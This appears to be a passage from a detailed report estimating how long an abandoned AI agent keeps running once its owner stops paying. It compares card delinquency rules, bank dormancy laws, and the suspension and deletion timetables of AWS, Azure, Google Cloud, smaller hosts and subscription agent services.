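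Issuers can block a card long before that, and they don't publish the day they do it. Capital One warns in *What you should know about late credit card payments* that a late payer might be unable to make new purchases until the account is up to date. In *What Happens When My Credit Card Goes Delinquent?*, last updated in December 2025, Discover says it may suspend, revoke or write off an account depending on how long the bill has gone unpaid. American Express' *What Happens If You Default on a Credit Card?* puts the start of delinquency at 30 days and default at 180. It adds that the issuer may close the account if it isn't satisfied with the customer's response, and an absent owner won't send one.

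Suppose the owner of the example agent misses a card payment due on 1 March 2029 and never pays again. The payment is 180 days late on 28 August, so the bank must write off the debt by the end of that month. The host charges the card on the first of each month, so at most five more charges can go through, from April to August, before the 1 September charge fails. If the bank blocks new purchases at 60 days (an invented figure), only the April charge succeeds, because the payment is 61 days late by 1 May. If the bank blocks the card at the first missed payment, the April charge fails too.

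Before a bank may treat a late account as current again without collecting everything owed, the borrower must show a renewed willingness to pay and make three minimum payments in a row.

An unpaid credit card therefore keeps an abandoned agent running for about six months at most, and probably less. The agent runs longer only if someone or something pays the card bill.

### When a bank account pays automatically

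Many people have their card bill paid automatically from a bank account. The agent then keeps running until that account runs out of money, unless the bank or the state intervenes first.

The best-documented example of payments continuing unattended is the case of Pia Farrenkopf, who lived alone in Pontiac, Michigan. AP's *Woman whose mummified body found in Pontiac home remembered* (2015) reports that her bank account held $87,199.80 when she left her job in May 2008 and received no deposits after that. She made her last withdrawal on 25 February 2009. Grunge's *How An Overdraft Lead To The Discovery Of A Mummified Body* says authorities concluded that she probably died around then. The account still held about $54,000, and Consumerist's *Michigan Woman’s Death Unnoticed For 5 Years* (2014) reports that her mortgage and utility bills were paid from it automatically. When the money ran out,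 the bank that held the mortgage sent warnings, got no reply and foreclosed, FOX 17 (2014) reported. Workers repairing the house found her body in March 2014.

Grunge says the money ran out in March 2013, while Now I Know's *The Mystery of Pia Farrenkopf* says late 2013. Either way, the bank kept paying for more than four years after Farrenkopf last withdrew money herself. The balance must have fallen by roughly $950 to $1,100 a month, presumably nearly all of it for the house. Adding an agent that cost $45 a month would have emptied the account only two or three months sooner. For most owners, too, how long the money lasts will depend mainly on the rent or mortgage.

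Suppose instead that the example agent's card draws on a checking account that holds $3,000 and pays for nothing else. At $45 a month, the money lasts 66 months, or 54 if the bank also charges a $10 monthly fee. Either is long enough for the rules on inactive bank accounts to matter.

If a customer doesn't contact the bank or start any account activity for three to five years, depending on the state, the bank must usually try to reach the customer and then hand the balance to the state, according to *When is a deposit account considered abandoned or unclaimed?* (2021) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC says on a related page that banks may charge a recurring fee on inactive accounts, which would drain the balance faster.

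Whether the agent's own payments count as activity depends on where the owner banks. Colorado Revised Statutes' *Indication of apparent owner interest in property* counts automatic withdrawals that the owner authorized earlier, so each payment restarts the inactivity period and the money can run down to zero. But Illinois Compiled Statutes' *Indication of apparent owner interest in property* excludes recurring transfers through ACH, the US system for moving money directly between bank accounts. In a state with that rule, the $3,000 account could go to the state treasury with more than a third of the money unspent.

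The Illinois exclusion mentions only ACH. Automatic payment of a credit card bill from a checking account would normally go by ACH. A host's debit card charge goes through the card network instead, so on a plain reading it still counts as a withdrawal and restarts the clock. That result seems odd, and a court or a bank might read the law differently.

Banks also have dormancy rules of their own, which apply much sooner. Under Wells Fargo's *Deposit Account Agreement* (2024), a checking account becomes dormant after 12 months without activity that the customer starts, and recurring automatic payments don't prevent this unless state law says otherwise. The bank may then restrict online payments, wire transfers and some transfers between accounts. Its list doesn't mention charges that a merchant or card issuer collects, so the agent's payments may well continue, but the list is not exhaustive.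 (For a different purpose, the same contract does count recurring card payments as activity. They can stop the bank from closing an account whose balance has reached zero.)

Other banks reserve the right to go further and refuse to pay items from an inactive account, as in a sample clause on Law Insider, a website that collects contract language. Another sample there makes an ordinary checking account inactive after 11 months and doesn't count automatic recurring payments as activity. A bank with both clauses could stop an agent's payments less than a year after its owner last used the account, however much money was left, though the bank in the Pontiac case kept paying.

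A debit card takes money straight from the account, so there is no 180-day cushion when the balance runs out, though the bank may still cover some charges. Chase's *Deposit Account Agreement* (2026) lets the bank pay or refuse any charge that exceeds the balance. On personal accounts, Chase generally refuses "everyday" debit card purchases that exceed the balance unless the customer has opted in, and it relies on the merchant's label to tell everyday purchases from recurring ones. A monthly hosting bill might therefore go through when an automatic reload of model credit fails on the same day. A customer who has linked a savings account as backup gets more time, because Chase transfers money from it automatically.

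### Four kinds of owner

Bank records and λ together give very different prospects to four people who might each leave the example agent running.

| Owner | What is likely to end the payments | Longest plausible case |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetful, but still using the card | A decision to cancel, or a card replacement that doesn't reach the merchant | Many years |
| Dead | News of the death reaching the bank, or an unpaid card bill | Until the bank balance runs out or the state takes it |
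| Insolvent | The issuer blocking the card | About six months after the first missed card payment |
| Employee who has left | The company cancelling the card or questioning the charge | As long as the company keeps paying |

λ applies only to the forgetful owner. This owner's salary still arrives, the card bill gets paid and the bank account never becomes inactive, so the payments may never fail. The chance that such an owner makes no decision in five years is less than one in 100,000 at an attention rate of 0.18, and about 6% at 0.045. If thousands of people own agents like this, a good number of the agents would still be running after five years at service I's rate.

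After the owner dies, how long payments continue depends mostly on whether somebody tells the bank. Once it receives proper notice, Wells Fargo may freeze the account until it has documents and instructions about the remaining money. A family that reports the death in the first week could stop the agent's payments within the month. But if the account has a second owner, it usually passes to the survivor, who may not know about the agent and let the charges continue.

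If nobody reports the death, how long the agent runs depends on the payment method. A credit card without automatic payment falls under the 180-day limit, which also applies to the debts of dead customers. With automatic payment, the agent may run for years, as the bill payments in Pontiac did, but the card may expire with nobody to activate its replacement. Chase deactivates an old debit card when the customer activates the new one, so if nobody activates the replacement, the old card should keep working at least until its printed expiry date.

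Payments can be expected to end soonest when the owner is insolvent. Under the Federal Reserve policy, a bank must generally write off a card debt within 60 days of hearing from the bankruptcy court, unless it can show that repayment is likely. Without a bankruptcy case, the limit is again 180 days past due. People who are short of money also have good reason to read their statements closely, so λ is probably higher for them than for anyone else in the table. Someone who has stopped opening letters from the bank might be an exception, but their card will soon stop working because the bill is unpaid.

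How long payments continue is hardest to estimate when the employee who ran the account has left the company. The company will probably cancel a card in that person's name, and the next charge will then fail, but the departure doesn't affect charges to a shared company card. Warning emails go to a mailbox that the company may have shut, and the only person who sees the charge is someone in finance who doesn't know what it is for.

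Banks ask companies to report when an authorized signer loses authority over an account. Wells Fargo, for instance, requires prompt written notice. This notice protects the bank account from the former employee, but it does not stop a hosting company that already has the card details from charging the card.

A $15 charge for cloud hosting looks normal on a technology company's statement, and a cautious accountant may pay it rather than risk switching off something a customer depends on. The study of subscriptions excluded business cards, so it can't be used to estimate the attention rate in such a company. The rate could be high, if somebody reviews every recurring charge each quarter, or close to zero. If it is close to zero, the payments would end only when the company replaces the card without passing on the new details, changes banks or goes out of business.

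## What Amazon, Microsoft and Google do when a bill goes unpaid

If a charge fails and nobody pays the bill, the host decides how much longer the agent runs. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all publish some information about how long they keep the data of customers who haven't paid, but none of them publishes the grace period, g, which is how long a virtual machine keeps running after the first failed charge.

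The companies' documents describe what works and what doesn't in each state of an overdue account. The Amazon and Google contracts allow those two companies to act almost immediately when a bill goes unpaid.

### Amazon before suspension

Suppose AWS tries to charge the example agent's card on 3 September 2028 for August's $15, and the bank declines. AWS may then try any other valid card on the account. AWS's *Customer Agreement What's Changed* describes this term, added to the contract in February 2025, as a clarification, so AWS may have been charging other cards before then. A second card that the owner entered and forgot about could keep the agent running for years.

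If no card works, the customer is in breach of the payment terms, and AWS may suspend the account as soon as it gives notice. An unopened email would presumably count as notice. AWS doesn't have to suspend the account immediately. It can charge interest of 1.5% a month, about 23 cents on $15, or suspend only some services. Until it acts, the machine keeps running and the data stays intact.

Customer reports are weak evidence of how long accounts keep running after a missed payment. In *RDS*, a thread on AWS's support forum, a customer describes missing the payment for the last billing cycle and then losing service, which suggests a suspension within a month or two of the missed charge. The post gives no dates. Such posts are also biased toward early suspensions, because people whose accounts keep running for three months with an unpaid bill have no reason to ask for help.

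AWS may also suspend a customer that goes bankrupt or stops operating normally, even if its card still works. This could shut down an agent left behind by a failed startup, but AWS would first have to learn that the startup had failed, and it has little reason to investigate a $15 account.

### What suspension does to a running machine

According to AWS's published list of account states, a suspended account is unusable because AWS has restricted access to it. The holder can still view bills and contact support. This description does not establish whether the account's machines are still running.

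David C says in a forum answer that AWS does not immediately terminate running machines, which suggests that they may keep running while a bill is unpaid. Two customers' reports differ. In *Urgent* (2025), a customer who had just paid an overdue bill found every machine listed as "running" but could not connect to any of them, and the websites they hosted were down. In *FOR TWO DAYS, MY ACCOUNT IS LOCKED AND EC2 IS DOWN*, a customer with a suspended account reports that the machine had stopped. These are anecdotes from people in a hurry, but both could be accurate, since AWS might cut off the network first and stop the machine later, or might treat accounts differently.

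A machine that is on but unreachable could still be running the agent's program, but the agent would also need to send requests out to fetch web pages and call a model company. The websites in the 2025 report were down, so incoming requests were failing, but a block on incoming traffic alone would not stop outgoing requests. A forum member suggested in that thread that suspension sometimes detaches or reconfigures network components, which might well cut traffic in both directions, but this does not come from AWS documentation.

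AWS also has a reason to stop these machines. Its agreement lets it waive charges for the period after suspension unless the customer is reinstated. A machine left on may therefore be using capacity that nobody will pay for, though the loss on a $15 machine would be small.

Someone could settle the question cheaply by renting a small machine, having it send a message to an outside server every minute, letting the card payment fail, and noting when the messages stop. This would also measure g. Without such a result, it seems best to treat suspension as the end of the agent.

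Suspension also makes the agent harder to switch off deliberately. The customer can't delete anything in a suspended account, and AWS says its support staff can't do it for them. If the owner learns during those 30 days that the agent has been sending nonsense to strangers, they would have to pay the debt before deleting the machine. Revoking the agent's key at the model company would be quicker and would work whether or not the machine is still on.

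Managed databases, which AWS runs for the customer, seem harder to recover after a suspension than ordinary machines. According to the reply in the *RDS* thread, when AWS suspends an account for non-payment, it saves a snapshot of each database and then deletes the database. The customer has to restore it from the snapshot after paying. AWS's *Account suspension and reinstatement* describes a similar process for Lightsail, its simplified hosting product, where the customer may have to ask support for the snapshot and build a new database from it. An agent that keeps its notes in such a database would stop working at suspension and not resume by itself when somebody paid the bill.

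### Sixty days or ninety

AWS closes an unpaid account 30 days after suspending it. This matches its contract, which lets AWS terminate the agreement if the customer hasn't fixed the problem by then.

AWS's documentation is inconsistent about what happens next. According to the support article revised in March 2026, the closure becomes permanent after 60 days. The account management reference instead gives a "post-closure period" of 90 days, after which AWS deletes the account's content.

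As written, the two documents conflict. Their figures can't be separate limits for reopening an account and for dealing with old bills, because the reference explicitly lets customers reopen for the full 90 days. A different starting day doesn't explain the gap either. Although 60 days after closure is also 90 days after suspension, the reference counts its 90 days from closure.

Other AWS pages are consistent with the longer figure of 90 days. AWS's list of account states says a closed account stays visible in the console for 90 days, and *Why do accounts in my organization show as "suspended"* gives the same period. Both pages describe what the console displays, so they are weak evidence. The support article directly covers customers suspended for debt, and its revision date is known. Ninety days looks more like AWS's general rule, but an owner who wants the data back should plan on 60.

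Both documents also require the customer to pay within 30 days of closure, so an owner in debt has 60 days from suspension to pay, whichever figure is right. The disagreement affects only how long the data stays on Amazon's disks after that, when nobody can reach it.

AWS describes the 60 or 90 days as its practice, but neither period appears to be a contractual promise, so it could presumably delete content sooner. AWS does promise not to delete a customer's content for 30 days after most terminations, but this doesn't apply when it terminates an account over an unpaid bill.

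With an assumed grace period of 14 days, AWS would suspend the example account on 17 September 2028, stopping the agent, and close the account on 17 October. The owner could pay until 16 November. AWS would delete the content around 16 December according to the support article, or around 15 January 2029 according to the reference.

Owners lose domain names sooner. If a domain was registered through AWS, AWS sends daily emails for up to five days after the account closes and then suspends the domain. Depending on the registrar, it then deletes the domain within 30 days or releases it. An agent hosted elsewhere, with only its domain at AWS, would stop receiving messages at that domain about five weeks after the suspension.

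### Microsoft: working, then switched off

Microsoft is clearer than Amazon about what happens to the machine. In Microsoft's 2024 list of subscription states, a "past due" subscription still works fully, so the example agent could keep writing to its storage, and the owner could even start a second machine.

When the subscription becomes "disabled", Azure shuts down its virtual machines and takes back temporary internet addresses, but keeps the machines' disks. The agent would therefore almost certainly stop running, which is less clear on AWS.

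Microsoft doesn't publish how long a subscription can stay "past due" before Azure disables it. In the May 2026 version of its guide to reactivating a subscription, Microsoft says that a working subscription with an overdue invoice shows a warning that Azure will disable it for non-payment, and a disabled one shows a notice that payment wasn't received. The guide doesn't give the number of days between the two messages. Microsoft's *Resolve past due balance for your pay-as-you-go Azure subscription* states that if customers forget to pay, the service ends and the resources become unavailable, but it doesn't give a timeframe either.

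The 2026 guide's discussion of overdue bills doesn't mention the "warned" state, in which resources are already offline and Microsoft doesn't charge for them. If Azure still uses this state, the agent stops when it begins, and an estimate based on the agent running until the subscription is formally disabled would be somewhat too long.

Microsoft keeps the data much longer than the machine, deleting it 90 days after the service ends when a pay-as-you-go bill is forgotten. The 2024 list gives a range of 1 to 90 days because it covers several types of subscription, so 90 is the better figure for the example agent. During those 90 days the owner can retrieve or delete resources but can't create or change them. An Azure customer can therefore remove an unwanted agent without first paying the debt, which AWS doesn't allow.

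If someone pays, reactivation can take up to 24 hours. Most resources then resume automatically, though Microsoft recommends checking that they have. An agent set to start whenever its machine boots could be running again the next day without the owner restarting it.

An owner may also pay the agent's bill while trying to restore something else. According to a version of the past-due article on Microsoft's Chinese documentation site, a customer with several overdue subscriptions on the same card has to pay the whole balance at once, including charges from other Microsoft services. The card used for this payment becomes the default for every subscription that relied on the failed card. The global service probably works the same way. An owner who has forgotten the agent but needs another overdue Azure subscription on that card for work would then pay the agent's $15 too and move the agent to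 a new card, which might not expire for four or five years.

### Google: restrictions first, perhaps

Google is the least specific of the three about what it will do. Google Cloud says that if a payment is declined, it "might" stop the customer's services until the payment goes through. It may also restrict an overdue account in milder ways, by slowing its services, blocking access to certain workloads, or refusing requests for new projects and higher quotas.

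Restrictions on new projects or quotas wouldn't affect a small agent on one machine, because it needs neither. Slower service would probably just delay the nightly summary, while a block on its workload would stop the agent. Google doesn't publish the order in which it applies these measures, or say whether it applies them to every overdue account before stopping service completely.

Machines stop completely once Google suspends the billing account, though this may not happen instantly. Google warns that machines can keep consuming resources for "a short period" after a suspension, and that it will charge for this usage. The warning is about accounts that someone has broken into or that Google has suspended for unusual activity, but the same systems presumably shut down machines in unpaid accounts, so a similar lag is likely. Google doesn't say how long the period is, but hours seem more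 plausible than weeks.

An agent hosted on Google Cloud is less likely to restart by itself after the bill is paid. Google tells customers that they might have to reopen the billing account and start their virtual machines by hand, and that machines with local solid-state disks can't be restarted. Google may also have deleted some resources in the meantime. Its guide mentions a 30-day recovery period, but this is for projects that somebody has shut down. For unpaid accounts, the only published limit is the "protracted period" after which Google may remove machines.

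A charge can also be reversed after it succeeds. Suppose the owner doesn't recognize a Google Cloud charge on a card statement and asks the bank for the money back without looking for the agent. Google reviews the dispute and may contest it. If the bank sides with Google, the account stays active and the agent keeps running. If the bank sides with the owner, the account has an overdue balance and Google may act on it, which could stop the agent without the owner ever learning that it existed.

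In India, an automatic payment can fail even when the card is valid. Google says it may be unable to charge new accounts there automatically for usage above ₹5,000 because of a central bank limit. The example agent's hosting bill is far below that, but a larger agent's bill could exceed the limit in a busy month and become overdue even if the agent had enough money to pay it.

### A doubtful clause about 30 days

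ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, published what it presents as an excerpt from Google Cloud's contract in *Payment Obligations and Disputed Charges*. The excerpt, captured in May 2026, lets Google suspend an account that is "30 days or more overdue". If it is genuine, a card customer's machine would have at least 30 days after a failed charge before Google could suspend the account.

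The excerpt doesn't match Google's actual contract. A 2025 version of the Google Cloud terms of service lets Google suspend services after "any late payment", with no waiting period. The same sentence appears in the June 2026 text that ConductAtlas (2026) itself used for a later word-by-word comparison. The excerpt could be right only if Google added the 30 days and removed them again between those versions, but Google Cloud's change log for its terms lists no such changes.

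The excerpt may be a bad paraphrase, or it may come from a different agreement. Contracts for G Suite for Education, Google's older office software for schools, do give customers 30 days to pay before Google automatically suspends them, according to the wording on Law Insider. Unlike a school with that contract, somebody renting a virtual machine doesn't know their deadline.

Google's cloud terms have since become slightly stricter. From 2 September 2026, Google may suspend all or part of a customer's use after a late payment. It may also suspend a customer who isn't late, if they pay by a method that is authorized only after the payment has started, such as bank transfer, and Google reasonably judges that there is a risk of non-payment. The machine could then stop before any payment has failed, which would make g negative.

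Google's contract generally gives a customer 30 days to fix a serious breach before Google may end the agreement, but the customer's machine may already be off when those 30 days begin.

### The three timetables compared

| Stage | AWS | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge has failed, service continues | Machine runs, data intact | "Past due": machine runs, data intact | Machine may run normally or under restrictions, data intact |
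| Length of that stage (g) | Unpublished. AWS may suspend as soon as it gives notice | Unpublished | Unpublished. Google may suspend after any late payment |
| Service stops | "Suspended": machine unreachable, possibly still on | "Warned" or "disabled": machine off | "Suspended": machine off, perhaps after a short lag |
| Data after the stop | Kept but out of reach. Some databases may survive only as snapshots | Kept, read-only | Kept at first. Google may later remove machines |
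| Closure | 30 days after suspension | No separate stage | Possible, at an unpublished time |
| Deletion | 60 or 90 days after closure | 90 days after service ends (pay-as-you-go) | After a "protracted period" of unpublished length |
| If somebody pays in time | Services usually return within minutes after a card payment | Up to 24 hours, and most resources resume by themselves | The owner may have to start machines by hand |

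The Azure states date from 2024, the AWS suspension and closure rules from March 2026, and Google's billing guidance from September 2026.

### Why the grace period is unpublished

None of the three companies explains why it doesn't publish g, so the reasons have to come from their contracts and incentives.

Credit risk is the most obvious reason not to publish a fixed grace period. The example agent adds about 50 cents a day to its owner's hosting debt, so a host that waits 30 days risks another $15. A customer who rents $500 worth of processors a day would add $15,000 in the same time. If a provider promised everyone 30 days, anyone with a stolen card could run up that much debt. Without such a promise, the provider can cut off the customer with the large bill the same afternoon and still give the example agent's owner weeks to pay.

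The contracts fit this explanation. AWS and Google may bill a customer more often if they see a risk of non-payment, which keeps the possible loss small. Under its terms, Google has no obligation to extend credit, and since October 2025 the terms have explicitly allowed it to reduce or withdraw credit it has already given. Google may also require a risky customer to buy credit in advance for certain services.

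Microsoft gives similar advice to resellers, which sell Azure to their own customers and bear the loss if those customers don't pay. Its *Nonpayment, fraud, and misuse* suggests that resellers ask for prepayment before a customer's first transactions and refuse prepaid cards. It also tells them to be aggressive about dunning, which means sending increasingly firm payment reminders.

Providers also risk losing customers if they cut off service too quickly. Many failed charges come from customers who intend to pay but whose card has expired or hit its limit. Switching off a company's online shop over a declined $400 charge could cost the provider far more than that in later business. This is presumably why Microsoft lets past-due subscriptions keep working and Google accepts backup cards. A fixed public deadline would make it harder to vary this leniency by customer, and some customers would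 learn to pay on the last day.

A provider has reason to be patient with a small agent whose bill is steady, because the debt is tiny and the account may have years of successful payments behind it. But employees are unlikely to spend time on a $15 debt, so the provider probably follows an automatic schedule. If so, g may be fairly uniform among small card accounts at the same provider, even though nobody outside knows its value.

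### Business accounts that pay by invoice

Larger customers often pay by invoice, which gives them more time. At Google, payment by card is due as soon as the billing period ends or Google charges the card, while invoiced customers have until the due date on the invoice.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent uses $15 of computing in June and that invoices are due after 30 days. A customer whose card charge fails on 1 July is late that day, while a company that receives an invoice on 1 July isn't late until the end of the month. Invoicing therefore gives the agent about 30 extra days before g starts. Since an invoice has no charge that can fail, the natural date for the payment lapse is the due date of the first invoice that nobody ever pays.

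Questions about the bill can add more time. If a Google customer who pays by invoice disputes an amount in good faith before the due date, that amount doesn't count as late. An accountant who asks Google about a strange charge could unintentionally keep the agent running while Google investigates.

Paying by invoice also avoids the problem of card expiry. Microsoft suggests it to businesses whose Azure bill exceeds their card limit. But someone at the company has to approve or at least send each payment, so a person sees the bill every month. That person may not notice the agent's machine. If the company's whole cloud bill is $40,000, a forgotten $15 machine is less than 0.04% of it, and the company will pay because it needs everything else on the invoice. The agent could last as long as the company remains a customer.

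When a company stops paying altogether and Google suspends its billing account, every project linked to that account stops, however small its share of the debt.

AWS and Google, the two providers whose contracts deal with insolvency, treat it differently. AWS can still suspend a customer for being insolvent. In October 2025, Google removed insolvency as a ground for ending its agreement, but it can still suspend a customer for late payment, and a bankrupt company will probably fall behind soon.

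The published terms don't cover every customer. Google's online contract doesn't apply to customers who have signed a separate offline version. A large company may also have negotiated a notice period or a fixed number of days before suspension, but outsiders can't read those contracts.

Google Cloud lets resellers set their customers' terms of use and suspend service for unpaid bills. After a suspension, the customer's billing administrators receive an email and have to settle the matter with the reseller. The grace period therefore depends on the reseller, which may be a small local firm that phones late payers before suspending their service.

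## Smaller hosts and subscription agent services

Smaller companies are often more willing than Amazon, Microsoft or Google to say how long a customer can leave a bill unpaid before service stops. Their published limits range from one day to a month or more, so two agents whose cards fail on the same day can stop running weeks apart.

### Retries, reminders and cancellation

When a monthly charge fails, the merchant usually retries the card several times and emails the customer between attempts. If every attempt fails, the merchant cancels the subscription or stops the service. Many small merchants leave the retries to their payment processor.

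New Stripe merchant accounts allow up to eight payment retries within two weeks by default, according to Stripe's *Automate payment retries*. Stripe's software times the retries to improve the chance of payment; debit card payments in some countries, for example, are slightly more likely to succeed just after midnight. The merchant can make the period as short as one week or as long as two months, or write its own schedule of up to three retries. Paddle, another processor for subscription businesses, retries up to seven times over 30 days and then cancels the subscription. Paddle's *Payment Recovery* describes an optional service that also sends payment notices to the customer during those 30 days.

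Retries help most when the problem is temporary. Suppose the example agent's $15 hosting charge fails on 1 September because the owner's bank account is empty, and their salary arrives on the 10th. A retry on the 11th succeeds, so there is no payment lapse.

Retries help less when the bank has rejected the card itself. Stripe doesn't retry after what it calls a hard decline, which includes declines for lost cards, stolen cards and incorrect numbers. It also never retries cards issued in India. Expired cards aren't on its list of hard declines, so Stripe should still retry them, and an account updater might supply the new date in the meantime.

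Stripe retries the payment method attached to the subscription, even if the customer has since given the merchant a different default card. If an owner enters a new card to buy something else from the same host, Stripe may therefore keep retrying the failed card for the agent's subscription.

After the last retry, the merchant's settings determine whether Stripe cancels the subscription, marks it unpaid, pauses it or leaves it past due. If the subscription stays past due, Stripe keeps issuing invoices and trying to collect them. The host's own software, not Stripe, has to turn off the server, and it may do so before the retries end, long after, or, if it is badly written, never. So a processor's retry schedule is only a rough guide to g, the grace period.

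### Wasabi's ninety days

Wasabi rents out storage, where an agent could keep its memory while running on another company's machine. Wasabi's *Pay-Go Delinquency Timing*, as of March 2026, gives a day-by-day schedule for pay-as-you-go customers.

| Day | What Wasabi does | Effect on an agent that keeps its memory there |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Tries to collect and sends an email about each attempt | None |
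| 4–30 | Tries again on days 12 and 25, with a warning email each time | None |
| 31–60 | Blocks uploads | It can read old notes but can't save new ones |
| 61–89 | Blocks all access and stops issuing invoices | It can't read its notes either |
| 90 | Lists the account for deletion | The same |
| After 90 | Deletes the account | The notes are gone for good |

Suppose the example agent keeps its notes and summaries at Wasabi, and the invoice due on 1 September 2028 is never paid. The agent runs normally until 2 October, when Wasabi blocks uploads. That night it reads its notes from 1 October, compares the websites with them, writes a summary and fails to save it. The next night it starts from the same notes and repeats most of the work. Its model calls still cost $1 a day, so it could spend about $30 this way before Wasabi cuts off access on 1 November.

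If the owner wrote the program to treat missing notes as a sign of a first run, it will report every page on every website as new, every night. If the program exits with an error instead, a setting that restarts it after each crash will keep restarting it.

The grace period for this agent is about 30 days if it has to save what it learns and about 60 days if it only has to read, for instance to answer questions from a fixed set of documents. Its machine could be running normally the whole time, at a host where no bill is unpaid.

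If somebody pays on 15 November (day 75), the agent should get its notes back as they were on 1 October, with a gap of about six weeks.

In the warning emails, the time to suspension runs from the invoice's due date, but the time to deletion runs from the invoice date. If those dates differ, the owner has slightly less time to recover the data than shown in the table.

### Hosts that rent out small machines

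Companies that sell virtual machines for a fixed price have the shortest timetables. Time4VPS suspends a service one day after the due date, terminates it after three days and makes the data unrecoverable after seven (*How do you handle delayed payments?*). VPSDime allows three days before suspension and ten before permanent deletion (*When invoices are due, and what happens if you don't pay*). EuroVPS also suspends after three days, may terminate the account after seven, and then keeps backups for another 14. Liquid Web takes servers offline when it suspends an account, and deletes all their data once an invoice has gone unpaid for 28 days.

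These limits run from the due date, but g runs from the first failed charge, which can come earlier. EuroVPS charges cards when it sends the invoice, 14 days before payment is due. If a charge fails on 1 September, the invoice falls due on 15 September and EuroVPS can suspend the machine from 18 September, so g is at least 17 days. VPSDime and Time4VPS also send invoices about two weeks ahead. If they charge cards at that point, g is 17 days for VPSDime and 16 days for Time4VPS. If they wait until the due date, g is three days for VPSDime and one day for Time4VPS.

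DigitalOcean, which is popular with individual developers, used to publish part of its timetable for unpaid accounts. In March 2026 it said it permanently deleted all of an account's machines and data after 14 days of suspension. The 28 May 2026 version of DigitalOcean's *Late Payments* says only that the company "may" delete them, that how quickly it acts depends on the account, and that it doesn't publish fixed timelines.

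The stages themselves haven't changed. If DigitalOcean can't collect from any card on the account, it stops the customer from creating new machines but leaves existing ones running. When it suspends the account, it powers those machines down. An agent could fail earlier if it keeps its files in Spaces, DigitalOcean's storage product, because the company sometimes blocks access to Spaces when an account is past due but not yet suspended.

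Hetzner, a German host, also handles unpaid accounts case by case. According to its *Payment Overview* (2025, last changed in July 2026), Hetzner charges the card a few days after issuing an invoice and gives customers ten days to pay before the first reminder. After further warnings, it may lock a server, cancel it, or delete the whole account. It usually acts faster with new customers to limit fraud. An agent whose owner paid reliably for three years before disappearing may therefore get more time than one whose owner disappeared in the first month.

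An agent on a very cheap server gets extra time at Hetzner before any charge can fail. Hetzner doesn't issue an invoice until the amount exceeds €10 or has stayed below that threshold for three months. A server that costs €4 a month reaches €12 in the third month, so the customer gets one invoice for all three. If the card stopped working just after the previous payment, the server would run for about three months before the payment lapsed, and the grace period would start only then. The example agent's $15 server wouldn't get this extra time because its monthly bill is already above the threshold.

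Akamai's cloud business grew out of Linode, and the old Linode forum still has the clearest account of how it handles unpaid accounts. In Linode's *Delinquent Account*, a staff member describes regular reminders, then a warning, then deletion, but doesn't say how many days each takes. *Delay to pay*, an older thread, says that the time varies and that a support ticket will warn the customer. Linode saves a deleted machine's data as an image, a file the customer can use to build a new machine after paying. The image usually expires after around 90 days. Akamai's *Billing FAQ* adds that new accounts get a mid-month bill only if their costs pass $50, so the example agent would be charged once a month.

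| Host | Machine goes off | Data deleted | After a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time4VPS | 1 day after the due date | Terminated at 3 days, unrecoverable at 7 | Restarts automatically if only suspended |
| VPSDime | 3 days after the due date | 10 days after the due date | Restarts automatically if only suspended |
| EuroVPS | From 3 days after the due date | Termination possible after 7 days, backups kept 14 more | Needs full payment and a €75 fee |
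| Liquid Web | Unpublished | 28 days unpaid | Restarts automatically if only suspended |
| DigitalOcean | Unpublished | Unpublished (until spring 2026, 14 days after suspension) | Owner restarts machines by hand |
| Hetzner | Unpublished | Unpublished | Reactivates automatically, unless it has already given notice of termination |
| Akamai (Linode) | Unpublished | Unpublished, saved image lasts about 90 days | Owner rebuilds deleted machines from the image |

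Contabo's *What happens if I miss a payment?* describes suspension followed by cancellation, and warns that the company can't rule out data loss if the customer never gets in touch.

Credit risk probably explains much of this pattern, as it does at the large clouds. VPSDime customers pay a fixed price in advance for each period, so when the company promises three extra days, it risks only three days' use of one small machine. DigitalOcean bills for use after the fact, so it has more to lose. Its May 2026 page also describes charging some customers before the end of the month once their balance reaches a set amount, which the March version didn't mention. Both changes would help it limit bad debts, though DigitalOcean doesn't give its reasons. Wasabi still publishes its dates even though it also appears to bill for use, but it blocks uploads after a month, which keeps the debt from growing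 much.

The last column of the table matters if a late payment arrives without the owner thinking about the agent. At VPSDime, paying the overdue invoice on day five would bring the machine back, usually quickly, and an agent set to start with its machine would resume after a gap of about two days. At DigitalOcean, machines stay off after payment until the customer turns them on, according to *I've paid my bill so why aren't my services online?* An owner who pays only to clear a debt would therefore leave the agent off.

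### Agents sold by subscription

Some companies sell the whole agent as one product, as OpenAI does with its dots, so the owner never rents a server or opens a model account. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the September launch announcement, describes a dot as a personal assistant inside ChatGPT that has its own cloud computer and can work around the clock. At launch, only the more expensive plans included one. *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 OpenAI added them to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month.

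That $20 pays for both the computer and the model, so a dot has no separate bills that could fail at different times, and no second company's grace period applies.

DigitalOcean's *How to Pay Your Bill* says that the company's Managed Agents service requires promotional credit or a positive prepaid balance, so those agents don't get the leniency that DigitalOcean gives to machines with past-due bills.

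### When a renewal fails

OpenAI does not appear to have published a rule for what happens to a dot when the subscription renewal fails. *ChatGPT*, OpenAI's November 2026 index of ChatGPT help articles, lists two articles about dots, one on getting started and one on privacy, security and safety, and neither title mentions failed payments. It is unknown how many times OpenAI retries the payment, how long any grace period lasts, or what happens to the dot's files.

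If a ChatGPT subscription fails to renew, the account probably falls back to the Free plan and the dot stops, judging by the plan rules and by what happens after a deliberate cancellation. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* names only paid plans, and Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026) says that the Free plan and the cheaper Go plan don't include a dot. When a customer cancels, the paid features last until the end of the billing period, and the account and its chats remain afterwards, according to Engadget's *How to cancel your ChatGPT subscription (and why you might want to)*.

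As an illustration, if OpenAI waited two weeks for payment, as a merchant using Stripe's default schedule might, a dot whose renewal failed on 1 September would stop around the 15th. Customers who subscribed through Apple's or Google's app store have to cancel through that store, according to OpenAI's *How do I cancel my ChatGPT subscription?*. The store presumably handles their failed payments on its own schedule.

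Scheduled tasks, a simpler ChatGPT feature, might survive a failed renewal. A task runs at a set time, or in response to an event such as a new email, and reports back to the user. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* lists a limit of three active tasks on the Free plan and five on Plus. Free users can run a recurring task once a day but can't choose the exact time or use tasks that respond to events.

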